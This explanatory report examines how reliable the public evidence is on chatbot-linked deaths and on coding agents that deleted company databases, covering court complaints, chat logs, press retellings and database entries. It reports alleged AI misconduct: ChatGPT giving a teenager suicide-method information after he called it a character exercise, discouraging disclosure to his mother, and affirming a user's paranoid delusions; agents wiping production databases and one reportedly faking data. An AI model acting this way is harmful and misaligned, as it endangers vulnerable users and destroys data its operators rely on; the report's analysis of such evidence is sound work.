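# How reliable is the evidence on chatbot harm and destructive AI agents?

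## What the public record of an AI incident is made of

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, under some definitions, comes close to causing it. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in use and found that most policy definitions, including that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), require actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms that its editors build mostly from news reports, also includes near misses and accepts entries for harms that are only "alleged".

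Two kinds of incident recur in the court filings and news reports of 2025 and 2026. In one, a person comes to harm after long use of a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed messages with text from a language model. Relatives and former users describe suicides, psychiatric crises and delusional spirals, which are long exchanges in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief step by step. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over harms to young users, joining dozens of private plaintiffs (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). The states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

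In the other kind of case, an agent destroys data. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or use the internet. According to the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, an agent deleted the company's live customer database in nine seconds in April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*).

The public learns about AI incidents almost entirely from documents, most of which are based on a record that a machine made at the time.

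### What chatbots and agents record

A chatbot conversation leaves a record as a by-product. When the user sends a message, the app passes it to the model along with the earlier conversation and, usually, a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company. The app then stores the message and the model's reply. The chat log is the stored sequence of messages and any metadata the company kept, such as times and the model version.

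Companies also produce records about the conversation. Sidhu and colleagues describe automated filters that screen messages in real time and slower monitors that later review flagged exchanges and stored logs. The complaint over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, relies partly on such data, including a count of messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged for self-harm (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

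An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and writes the next step, often a command. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes another step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a full record of the loop contains: the system prompt and the user's prompts, outside text that the agent read, the model's reasoning, its actions, tool outputs, and metadata. The paper calls this record the activity log. An action log is narrower and contains only the commands an agent ran and their results. The surrounding software records it, not the model, so a deletion normally appears in it whether or not the model's own text mentions one.

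People cite two kinds of text written by the model as evidence of why it acted. A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, is text the model writes before it answers or acts. It can show a false assumption just before it did damage, although Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always match the process behind the action. A self-explanation, which newspapers often call a confession, is the model's account, after the event, of why it did something. It may be a confabulation, which is a plausible account of one's own behaviour given without intent to deceive and without access to the real causes.

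These records are rarely held in one place. A ChatGPT user can read the messages in their account, while OpenAI, which runs the app and develops the model, holds the company's records. When an agent is involved, the record is often spread across more companies. At PocketOS, the founder, Jer Crane, could see the conversation. The agent ran inside Cursor, a coding app; the model, Claude Opus 4.6, came from Anthropic; and the deletion command went to Railway, which hosted the data. Each of these firms would normally have logged a different part of the incident. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes Anthropic as operating Cursor, a small error that would send an investigator to the wrong company for the action log.

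### From the event to what people believe

An event leaves a stored record, someone selects part of that record, an interested party gives an account, the press reports it, and a database adds an entry. Information can be lost or added at every stage.

Some of what happened never enters the record. A chat log doesn't show what the user did away from the screen unless the user typed it in. It may also lack metadata, such as which model wrote the replies. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and could not identify the model for nine of them. Companies also delete logs. According to Ezell and colleagues, in mid-2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies.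 Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the company stored nothing by default.

Whoever holds the record then chooses what to show. People excerpt chat logs for a purpose, such as a court filing or an article. Even an accurate excerpt chosen honestly can mislead, because it may leave out forty messages in which the chatbot behaved differently. When a Replit coding agent wiped an entrepreneur's database in July 2025, his live-blogging made the incident famous, but he did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack pointed out. Researchers select as well. Moore and colleagues found their participants through a survey and a support group, and they excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no signs of delusion. They acknowledge that the sample is not representative.

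The first public account usually comes from someone with a stake in the incident. In the chatbot cases, this is often a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, which states allegations rather than findings. Plaintiffs write it before discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over evidence, so they often lack the company's full records. In the agent cases, it is often a post by the owner of the data. Crane published his on X, where he also wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Such accounts can still be true, but the author's stake is a reason to check which way the account leans and to give more credit to statements that go against its author's interest. For example, after a command from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the database of the course platform DataTalks.Club in early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, wrote that he had "over-relied on the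 AI agent", according to Fortune (2026).

A press report can add evidence that no party supplied. The parents of a Seattle woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT guided her off an anti-seizure drug before her death. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* gives the medical examiner's finding on the cause of her death and her neurologist's view of the advice, neither of which depends on the chat log. But its account of why she began to worry about the drug comes from a TechCrunch summary of a New York Times review of her chat history, and each retelling could have shortened the account or shifted its emphasis.

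The PocketOS reports show how quickly this goes wrong over a few days:

- Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, credits part of the agent's self-explanation to Crane, so that the founder seems to admit to guessing.
- Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) has the agent misreading a command to clean up unused resources. The self-explanation in the same article contains the opposite claim, that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.
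- Jacobs reports a permanent loss of about three months of data, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. The two may describe different moments, but a reader of either one would not know that there was a conflict.

Incident database entries leave out even more of the story, as the DataTalks.Club case shows. Grigorev first told it in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, whose subtitle says he will explain how he got the database back. Fortune also reported that he recovered it with help from his cloud provider's support staff. The Tom's Hardware headline said two and a half years of records were "nuked in an instant". OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), a catalogue entry whose text is labelled "AI generated",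 says Grigorev lost 2.5 years of data. It refers to "mitigation steps" but never mentions the recovery. Grigorev's own title says he dropped the database, while the Tom's Hardware and OECD headlines attribute the deletion to the software. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still lists "permanent data loss", although the user had recovered his data by the time Fortune (2025) covered the case. A researcher who tallied losses from these entries would count data that the owners had recovered.

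### Four questions to keep apart

Assessing such a case involves four separate questions: whether the event happened, what exactly the chatbot wrote or the agent did, what caused the harm, and how common such harm is. People often answer one and assume that settles the next.

The easiest part of an incident to establish is usually whether the harm happened, because a death or a lost database leaves traces outside the AI system. A medical examiner's report can establish the death, and a company can confirm the deletion. The exact words exchanged with a chatbot or commands run by an agent are harder to establish, because that requires a complete log in its original order.

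Most of the disagreement is about cause, even among people who accept the same facts. Nobody disputes that a command from Claude Code wiped Grigorev's platform. Fortune traced the wipe to a small setup mistake on a new laptop; Tom's Hardware blamed poor supervision and noted that Claude had advised against the shared setup; the OECD entry links the harm to the AI system's use and to missing safeguards. All three explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies. Cause is also disputed in the Raine case, which concerns a 16-year-old's suicide. Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the chat logs were authentic. OpenAI denies liability, and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports its argument that, to the extent the death can be attributed to any cause, the teenager's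 misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to it. Investigators can at least test the model's part with a replay, which means running the model again from a recorded point, many times or with one thing changed, to see what it tends to do, but they can't run the same test on the person.

Individual cases cannot show how common the harm is. That requires the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the whole population concerned, whatever the suspected cause. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages across 19 logs, which reached the researchers because somebody had come to harm. We cannot infer from this figure how often ordinary users see such messages, or how often people who do see them come to no harm. Studying only the cases that ended badly is called selection on the outcome, and it affects nearly every public source on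 these incidents.

The table sets the usual sources against the four questions. It assumes that the document is genuine; a forged screenshot settles nothing.

| Source | Did it happen? | What exactly did the chatbot write or the agent do? | What caused the harm? | How common is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing (complaint) | Partly: names, dates and the claim; the harm itself needs an outside record | Partly: excerpts, usually word for word, that one side chose | No: one side's allegation | No |
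| Complete chat log | Yes for the conversation, no for the harm | Yes, if nothing is missing | No: it gives timing, but little of the user's life outside the chat | No |
| Viral post | Partly: a lead, much stronger once the company confirms it | Partly: fragments that the poster chose | No: the poster's opinion | No |
| Journalist's reconstruction | Yes, if the reporter checked records or got confirmation; no, if it retells another outlet | Partly: as much of the log as the reporter read and quoted | Partly: outside experts and documents can narrow it | No |
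| Database entry | No: it is as good as the articles under it | No: a summary | No: its labels sort cases and do not test them | No: it counts reports, which follow news coverage |
| Self-explanation | No: the model can be wrong even about whether the data is gone | No: leads to check against the action log | No: it may be a confabulation | No |
| Reasoning trace | No: a plan is no proof of an act | Partly: the exact text before the act, without the result | Partly: a clue that may not match the real process | No |
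| Action log | Yes, for the commands it covers | Yes for commands and results, no for what the user intended | Partly: it gives the order of events, and a replay can test more | No from one log; an operator could work out a rate from all of its logs |

Several sources are stronger evidence than one only if they do not all rely on the same account. Live Science, Business Today, TechSpot (which ran the article by Jacobs) and Geo News all reported the PocketOS deletion, but all of them relied on Crane's account, so they count as one source on what the agent did. Railway's own record of the call it received would be a second source.

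## Reading chat excerpts quoted in a lawsuit

When a newspaper quotes what a chatbot wrote to someone who later died, the words often come from the complaint in a lawsuit. A complaint tells the defendant what the claim is and alleges facts that, if true, would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy. The plaintiff's lawyers write it to win, so they choose messages that support their claims, and they have no duty to give a balanced history of the conversation.

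The lawyers can't invent messages, though. In California and in the federal courts, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that evidence supports its factual claims or is likely to after further investigation, and a judge can punish a false certification. The lawyers also know that the other side may have the same log. A quotation in a complaint is therefore probably accurate, but the reader can't see what came before and after it.

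### Why a judge assumes the quotations are true

A defendant can usually try to end a lawsuit before anyone has produced evidence, by filing a demurrer in California state court or a motion to dismiss in federal court. The defendant argues that the plaintiff would lose even if everything alleged had happened, so the judge has to take the alleged facts as true. Otherwise, plaintiffs would have to prove their case before discovery, when the defendant may hold most of the evidence.

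The assumption applies to alleged facts, not to argument. If parents allege that a chatbot sent a certain message on a certain night, the judge assumes that it did. But if they allege that a death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", the judge can disregard that phrase and consider the facts alleged to support it.

When a judge lets a case proceed, it doesn't mean the judge has found the excerpts accurate or fair. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in May 2025. The parties then settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. After such a settlement, the excerpts remain allegations, no jury hears the rest of the conversation, and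 the documents the parties exchanged may never become public.

### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices. On August 26, they sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors in San Francisco Superior Court. Jay Edelson and the parents' other lawyers made seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

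The lawyers arrange the log as a story of decline. Their headings describe ChatGPT first as a "homework helper", then as a "confidant", and finally as a "suicide coach". Fortune (2025) reported that Matthew Raine used the same three terms when he testified to Congress that September. According to the complaint, Adam wrote in December 2024 that he found the possibility of suicide calming, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". The parents allege that in the following months it gave him detailed information about methods and continued the conversation after he described several attempts. They also quote it advising him not to open up to his mother and offering to help him write a farewell letter.

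Adam also discussed politics, philosophy, girls and family quarrels with ChatGPT, according to a report in the Oman Observer. Lawyers have little reason to quote those conversations in a case about his death, but a reader who sees only the excerpts may assume that all seven months of chats were like them.

The complaint also has visible cuts. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where somebody would find it and stop him. The lawyers quote ChatGPT asking him not to, then print an ellipsis, then continue with "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The ellipsis could stand for a few words or several paragraphs. Elsewhere they replace a whole reply with a note in brackets, "[Initially resists, providing crisis resources]". Adam answered that he was building a character, and ChatGPT complied. The lawyers quote only part of that reply and end it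 with another ellipsis.

Paragraph 40 has the same imbalance. It quotes five of Adam's most urgent messages but only summarises ChatGPT's answers, as "gentle suggestions to reach out for help, followed by continued engagement". The lawyers deserve some credit for disclosing replies that help the defendant, but they summarise most of the helpful replies and quote most of the harmful ones, and people remember quotations better than summaries.

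Two problems only become visible when a reader compares different parts of the document:

- In paragraph 9, the lawyers quote ChatGPT's answer to a technical question in the last conversation and end the sentence with a full stop. In paragraph 67, the same sentence continues with "but only under the right conditions". Nothing in the first version tells the reader that words are missing.
- In paragraph 8, the lawyers date the exchange about his parents and the farewell letter to five days before Adam's death. In paragraph 62, they date it to the early hours of April 10, the day before he died.

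Neither slip changes the substance of what ChatGPT allegedly wrote. The one about the date matters more, because an argument about what influenced him at the end depends on the order of events.

### Five counts from one chat log

The parents' lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. They repeat these figures in the *First Amended Complaint*. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In December the Washington Post reported 74 suicide warnings, based on an analysis of the account that the parents' lawyers had shared with it. Storyboard18, an Indian news site that retold the Post's story, describes the 74 warnings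 as alerts advising Adam to contact the national crisis line.

| Who counted | Unit | Number | Who wrote the text | Period | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' lawyers | Mentions of suicide | 213 | Adam | September 2024 to April 11, 2025 | Whether three mentions in one message count as one or three |
| Parents' lawyers | Mentions of suicide | 1,275 | ChatGPT | The same | The same, and whether the name of a crisis line counts |
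| Parents' lawyers, citing OpenAI's systems | Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 | Not stated | The same | What score makes a flag, and who ran the scoring |
| OpenAI | Directions to seek help from crisis resources or trusted individuals | More than 100 | ChatGPT | Up to his death; start unclear | What wording qualifies, and whether one reply can count twice |
| Washington Post, from the parents' lawyers' analysis | Crisis-line alerts | 74 | ChatGPT | December 2024 to April 2025 | Whether only a standard notice counts, or any mention of the line |

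All five numbers could be right. Suppose ChatGPT wrote one reply that used the word "suicide" three times, gave the crisis line's number and suggested that Adam talk to his brother. That reply could add three to the 1,275 mentions and one to the 74 alerts. It would add one or two to OpenAI's total, depending on whether the company counts replies or suggestions. It might also add one to the flagged messages.

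OpenAI's total should be higher than the Post's because it includes advice to talk to trusted people as well as referrals to a crisis line. It may also cover a longer period. All Global News' *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025) puts Adam's use at about nine months, which would mean he started before September, when the complaint's count begins. That article is a weak source because it is a rewritten press report.

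ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam's 213, but some of the difference may only reflect length, because chatbots usually write longer messages than their users. Referrals to help also add to ChatGPT's count. The US crisis line has the word "suicide" in its name, so if ChatGPT gave the full name in each of the 74 alerts, those alerts account for about 6% of its mentions. Counting mentions also doesn't distinguish replies that discourage suicide from replies that assist it.

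The 377 flags are harder to interpret. The parents' lawyers present them as what OpenAI's own systems recorded, but they don't explain how they obtained the scores or whether the flagged messages came from Adam, ChatGPT or both. In the complaint, they plead everything outside the parents' own knowledge "upon information and belief". OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so somebody could have scored the messages after Adam's death. Those scores would show what the tool can detect but not what OpenAI saw at the time. The number of flags also depends on the classifier as well as on the danger Adam was in. Only 181 of the 377 messages scored above 50% confidence, and a photograph of his preparations, from the last conversation, scored 0%.

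The numbers changed again as other outlets repeated them. Fortune (2025) reported the mentions and the flags separately. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* merged them, reporting that OpenAI's system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam. Daily Citizen's *ChatGPT ‘Coached’ 16-Yr-Old Boy to Commit Suicide, Parents Allege* attributed all the flagged messages to Adam and reported that more than half were flagged at 50% confidence or higher, although 181 out of 377 is 48%. Storyboard18 credited the Post's figures to the lawsuit, but the complaint's list of tallies includes neither the 74 alerts nor the Post's other headline number, 243 mentions of one method. The complaint lists 42 "discussions" of that method, which is compatible with 243 mentions if the discussions averaged about six mentions each.

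To compare such counts, someone would have to apply one written definition to the same complete log, with the same start and end dates, and count each speaker separately. The simplest unit to count is the message. A second person should code a sample independently to check whether the definition gives consistent results. Each count should also be reported as a share of all messages. In the amended complaint, the parents' lawyers write that the volume eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. A week at that rate would contain about 4,550 messages, and the 20 or so weekly flags they report for April 2025 would be less than 0.5% of them.

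A more useful statistic than any of the five would be how many of ChatGPT's replies referred Adam to help when he disclosed an intention to harm himself, and how many of those replies then gave him information he could use. Neither side has published that figure. The two sides disagree less about the referrals themselves. The count of 74 alerts comes from the parents' side, and a New York Times report held in the AI Incident Database describes Matthew Raine seeing help-line messages "again and again" in the chat. The parents argue that ChatGPT continued to assist Adam anyway.

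### The defence also selects

On the day OpenAI answered the parents' complaint, it wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It filed the transcripts under seal, so the court could read them but the public could not, and explained that it wanted to limit the sensitive evidence it cited publicly.

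But OpenAI's own public filing also quoted selected parts of the log. Reporters could read those excerpts but not the sealed transcripts, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The company pointed to passages in which Adam described having suicidal thoughts several years before he used ChatGPT, and others in which he told it that people had ignored his cries for help. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that a "full reading" of the history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death, but the public could not read the full history.

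The complaint also contains some of the evidence that OpenAI relies on. The parents' lawyers quote Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Both sides also use his attempts to reach other people. OpenAI cites his statements that people did not respond, and the parents cite ChatGPT's advice to keep his pain from his mother. These points are compatible, and a fair account of the log would include both.

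Edelson called OpenAI's response "disturbing", PC Gamer reported, and objected that the company was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use by engaging with ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. His objection addresses OpenAI's misuse defence more than its complaint about context. On December 17, however, OpenAI added a note to its page saying that the family had chosen to keep only a "select portion" of the transcripts under seal and that the company would follow the court's decision. If that is right, the parents were willing to make public much more of the log than they had quoted, which counts against their having hidden the rest. This is OpenAI's account of the parents' position, but OpenAI had little to gain from making them look open.

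### What the rules of evidence can correct

If a case reaches a hearing or trial where the parties introduce evidence, Federal Rule of Evidence 106, known as the rule of completeness, applies to partial quotations. When one party introduces part of a statement, the opponent can require the introduction of any other part, or another statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Since an amendment in December 2023, the opponent can do so even over a hearsay objection, which is an objection to using words spoken or written outside court as proof that they are true.

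California's counterpart, section 356 of its Evidence Code, applies to the state-court cases against OpenAI. When one party puts part of a conversation or writing in evidence, the other may inquire into "the whole on the same subject" and may introduce a separate conversation if it is necessary to understand the first.

In the Raine case, if the parents introduced ChatGPT's reply to Adam's claim that he was building a character, OpenAI could ask to include the earlier refusal, which the complaint shortens to a bracketed note. If OpenAI introduced a referral to a crisis line, the parents could ask to include the rest of that reply and what ChatGPT wrote next. Neither side would automatically get all seven months of messages into evidence. A judge would have to decide how much belongs to the same subject, which is difficult because ChatGPT's memory feature can carry details from one session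 into another.

The party offering a chat log must also authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party claims it is. A parent could testify about how they exported the account, or the company could certify its own records. This standard is low, and a log can meet it while missing hundreds of messages. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* reports that OpenAI filed a general denial in the Raine case. In California, a general denial disputes every material allegation. But OpenAI had already confirmed to the press that the logs were authentic, and it relies on them itself. The real dispute is about what the excerpts leave out and what the log means.

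These rules do not apply to a complaint, because a complaint is not evidence. They do not apply to press releases or newspaper articles either.

### Where the cases stand

By the end of 2026 the Raine suit was one of a large group. In November 2025 other plaintiffs asked the California courts to put eight cases against OpenAI before one judge. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls their motion "a partisan presentation." It lists five deaths among the eight cases, of people aged 16 to 48. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing for the estate of a woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself, and it accuses OpenAI of withholding his chat logs.

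Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which coordinated twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Coordinated lawsuits are managed together, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own case. Murphy did not rule on the accuracy of any excerpt. He stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over, and barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

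The proceeding later grew to 19 lawsuits, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count, too, needs to be split by speaker to show who kept returning to the idea.

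As of early December 2026, JCCP 5431 had no publicly reported merits ruling or trial date. The cases could be decided on a legal question instead. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) lists several unsettled ones, including whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has described it as a "software based service". If a court agreed that it is not a product, the product liability claims could fail without anyone testing the chat excerpts in court.

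Iowa, Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, each in its own courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). A state could win based on what OpenAI told consumers, without proving what caused any particular death. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced age-specific protections (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

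Mint also reports that the states refer to the families' wrongful-death cases. If a state repeats an excerpt from the Raine complaint, the excerpt still has only one source. But state attorneys general can often demand company documents before they sue, so their complaints are worth checking for messages or internal records that the families did not have.

### A checklist for reading an excerpt

- Read the quotation in the complaint itself and note the paragraph number. Check whether the plaintiffs have filed an amended version.
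- Search the document for other quotations from the same exchange, and compare their wording, endings and dates.
- Mark every ellipsis, row of asterisks, bracket and paraphrase. Treat the missing text as unknown, not as harmless or damning.
- Look for the user's message before the excerpt and the chatbot's next reply after it. If either is missing, don't describe the excerpt as a response to anything.
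- Separate the chatbot's words from the lawyers' verbs, such as "coached", "urged" or "validated".
- Find the defendant's answer and see which parts of the log it quotes. Where the two sides agree on the words, you can usually rely on them.
- For any count, write down the unit, speaker, period, definition, total number of messages and the person who did the counting. If you can't fill in all six, don't compare it with another count.
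- Find out whether the company has confirmed that the log is genuine, and whether anyone outside the lawsuit has read all of it.
- Record the stage the case has reached: allegation, pleading ruling, admitted evidence, verdict or settlement. Until a court has admitted the log or both sides have accepted the wording, write "the complaint quotes ChatGPT as writing", not "ChatGPT wrote".

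## Obtaining the whole chat log

Checking an excerpt against its context requires the whole log it came from. A living user can export it, a family can open a dead user's account or device, a party to a lawsuit can demand it in discovery, and the company can release it voluntarily.

| Route | What it usually yields | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own export | Every chat still in the account, with times | The user, or an employer that runs the account |
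| A dead user's account or device | The same, if the family can log in; otherwise whatever the device shows | Whoever controls the passcode, email or phone number; the company, if the family has to ask it for access |
| Discovery | The company's own copy, which may include flags and deleted chats it still holds | The company, by objecting; a judge, by narrowing the request or pausing the case |
| Voluntary release | Whatever the company selects | The company; privacy law may also limit what it can release |

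### Export and access after death

A ChatGPT user can request an export in the app's settings, and OpenAI sends a download link that expires after 24 hours. In the format OpenAI used through 2025, the download contained a web page for reading and a data file called conversations.json. The data file held more information, including times and model names, so an investigator should keep both. OpenAI can change the format, so it helps to save a copy, on the day of the export, of the help page that describes it.

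People in the European Union can also make an access request under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The right covers the personal data a company holds about someone, whether or not the export tool includes it, so a request might reveal safety flags. The regulation doesn't cover people who have died, so their families would have to rely on national law.

After a death, families often search the person's devices first. The Raines found their son's conversations that way, and Tech Justice Law Project describes a mother who found months of chats about suicide on her daughter's devices. A family that can open the app can request an export if it also controls the email account or phone that receives the link. It should request the export before sending any messages, deleting anything or closing the account, which starts the deletion of the account's chats.

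A family locked out of the account has to ask the company for the chat log. Most US states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which governs what an executor can demand. In general, an executor can obtain a dead person's digital files unless that person prohibited it, but needs the person's consent or a court order to obtain the content of electronic communications. The act predates the widespread use of chatbots, and it isn't obvious whether a conversation with one counts as a file or a communication.

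### From the lawyers to the public

Discovery gives the log to the other side's lawyers but not to the public. In February 2026, an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In the lawsuits that followed, OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on December 3, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already reported many of the conversations.

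OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police hadn't asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The company also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, but families can cite it if a company uses the act to refuse them.

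The released logs will still have gaps. Corley granted the plaintiffs' request to redact advice about explosives and other weapons. She rejected their request to redact potential sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor are central to the cases.

### The Soelberg and Adams cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025 at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot told him he wasn't mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him, and affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him. But the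 public chats contained no specific conversation about killing himself or his mother.

Soelberg, rather than a lawyer, chose what went into these videos, which makes them unusual evidence. He thought ChatGPT was confirming his divine purpose, so he had little reason to film replies that doubted it. The complaint by Adams's estate claims that the chatbot never suggested he speak with a mental health professional. The videos can show some of what ChatGPT wrote, but only the complete log could show that it never made that suggestion.

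First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on December 11, 2025. It relied on "conversations posted to social media", according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. The bank alleges that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement when it withheld the full chat history, Dataconomy reports. Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court on December 29. Her lawyers were still seeking transcripts from the days before the killing, according to Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*.

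The two estates have different claims to the log. Adams never used ChatGPT, so her executor is asking for someone else's conversations. Lyons represents the account holder, so her claim should be stronger, but when she sued, she also lacked the conversations from the last days.

In its response to the bank's suit, OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and promised to review the filings, but did not address the merits. Jay Edelson, who represents both the bank and the Raines, predicted that the logs would document ChatGPT's part "in detail". But OpenAI's refusal alone is not evidence of what the missing chats contain, because it could have refused either because they were damaging or because it was cautious about releasing a dead man's private conversations.

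OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit, arguing that it duplicated the state proceeding and would waste court resources (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*, 2026). Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT's design caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). His decision also preserved a second way to seek the logs, outside the state proceeding, where Judge Murphy had paused discovery motions.

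In November 2026, Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents Lyons, listed the federal case as active before Judge William Orrick. The firm's timeline included the complaint and the April ruling but no order to produce logs. Since discovery is usually private, OpenAI may have handed over the logs from the last days without any public record of it. Anyone writing about the case should treat the content of those days as unknown until a party or a court confirms that OpenAI did so.

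The date of the deaths needs checking. Courthouse News gives August 3 and reports that police found the bodies two days later. Hagens Berman gives August 5, which is probably the day the police arrived. A request for chat logs from the 48 hours before August 5 could miss the final conversations.

### Deleted and temporary chats

An export contains only the chats still in the account. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI normally erases its own copy within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. Temporary chats never appear in the user's history, but OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. So for about a month, OpenAI may have a conversation that an export would not include.

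A copyright case changed this for part of 2025. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of using their articles without permission, and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI might be deleting relevant logs. The court initially refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. But on May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted on a going forward basis", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

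Willison reproduces OpenAI's list of affected accounts in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu accounts, or business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing. The court released OpenAI from the obligation on October 9, 2025, with some exceptions.

If Soelberg had one of the covered accounts, OpenAI should have kept even the chats he deleted that summer. Adam Raine died 32 days before the order, so OpenAI could already have erased anything he had deleted. After a death today, a family may have only about 30 days to save a deleted chat, so they should immediately send the company a written demand to preserve the account. A company that expects a lawsuit has a duty to keep relevant evidence, and it would be hard for the company to deny expecting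 one after receiving such a letter.

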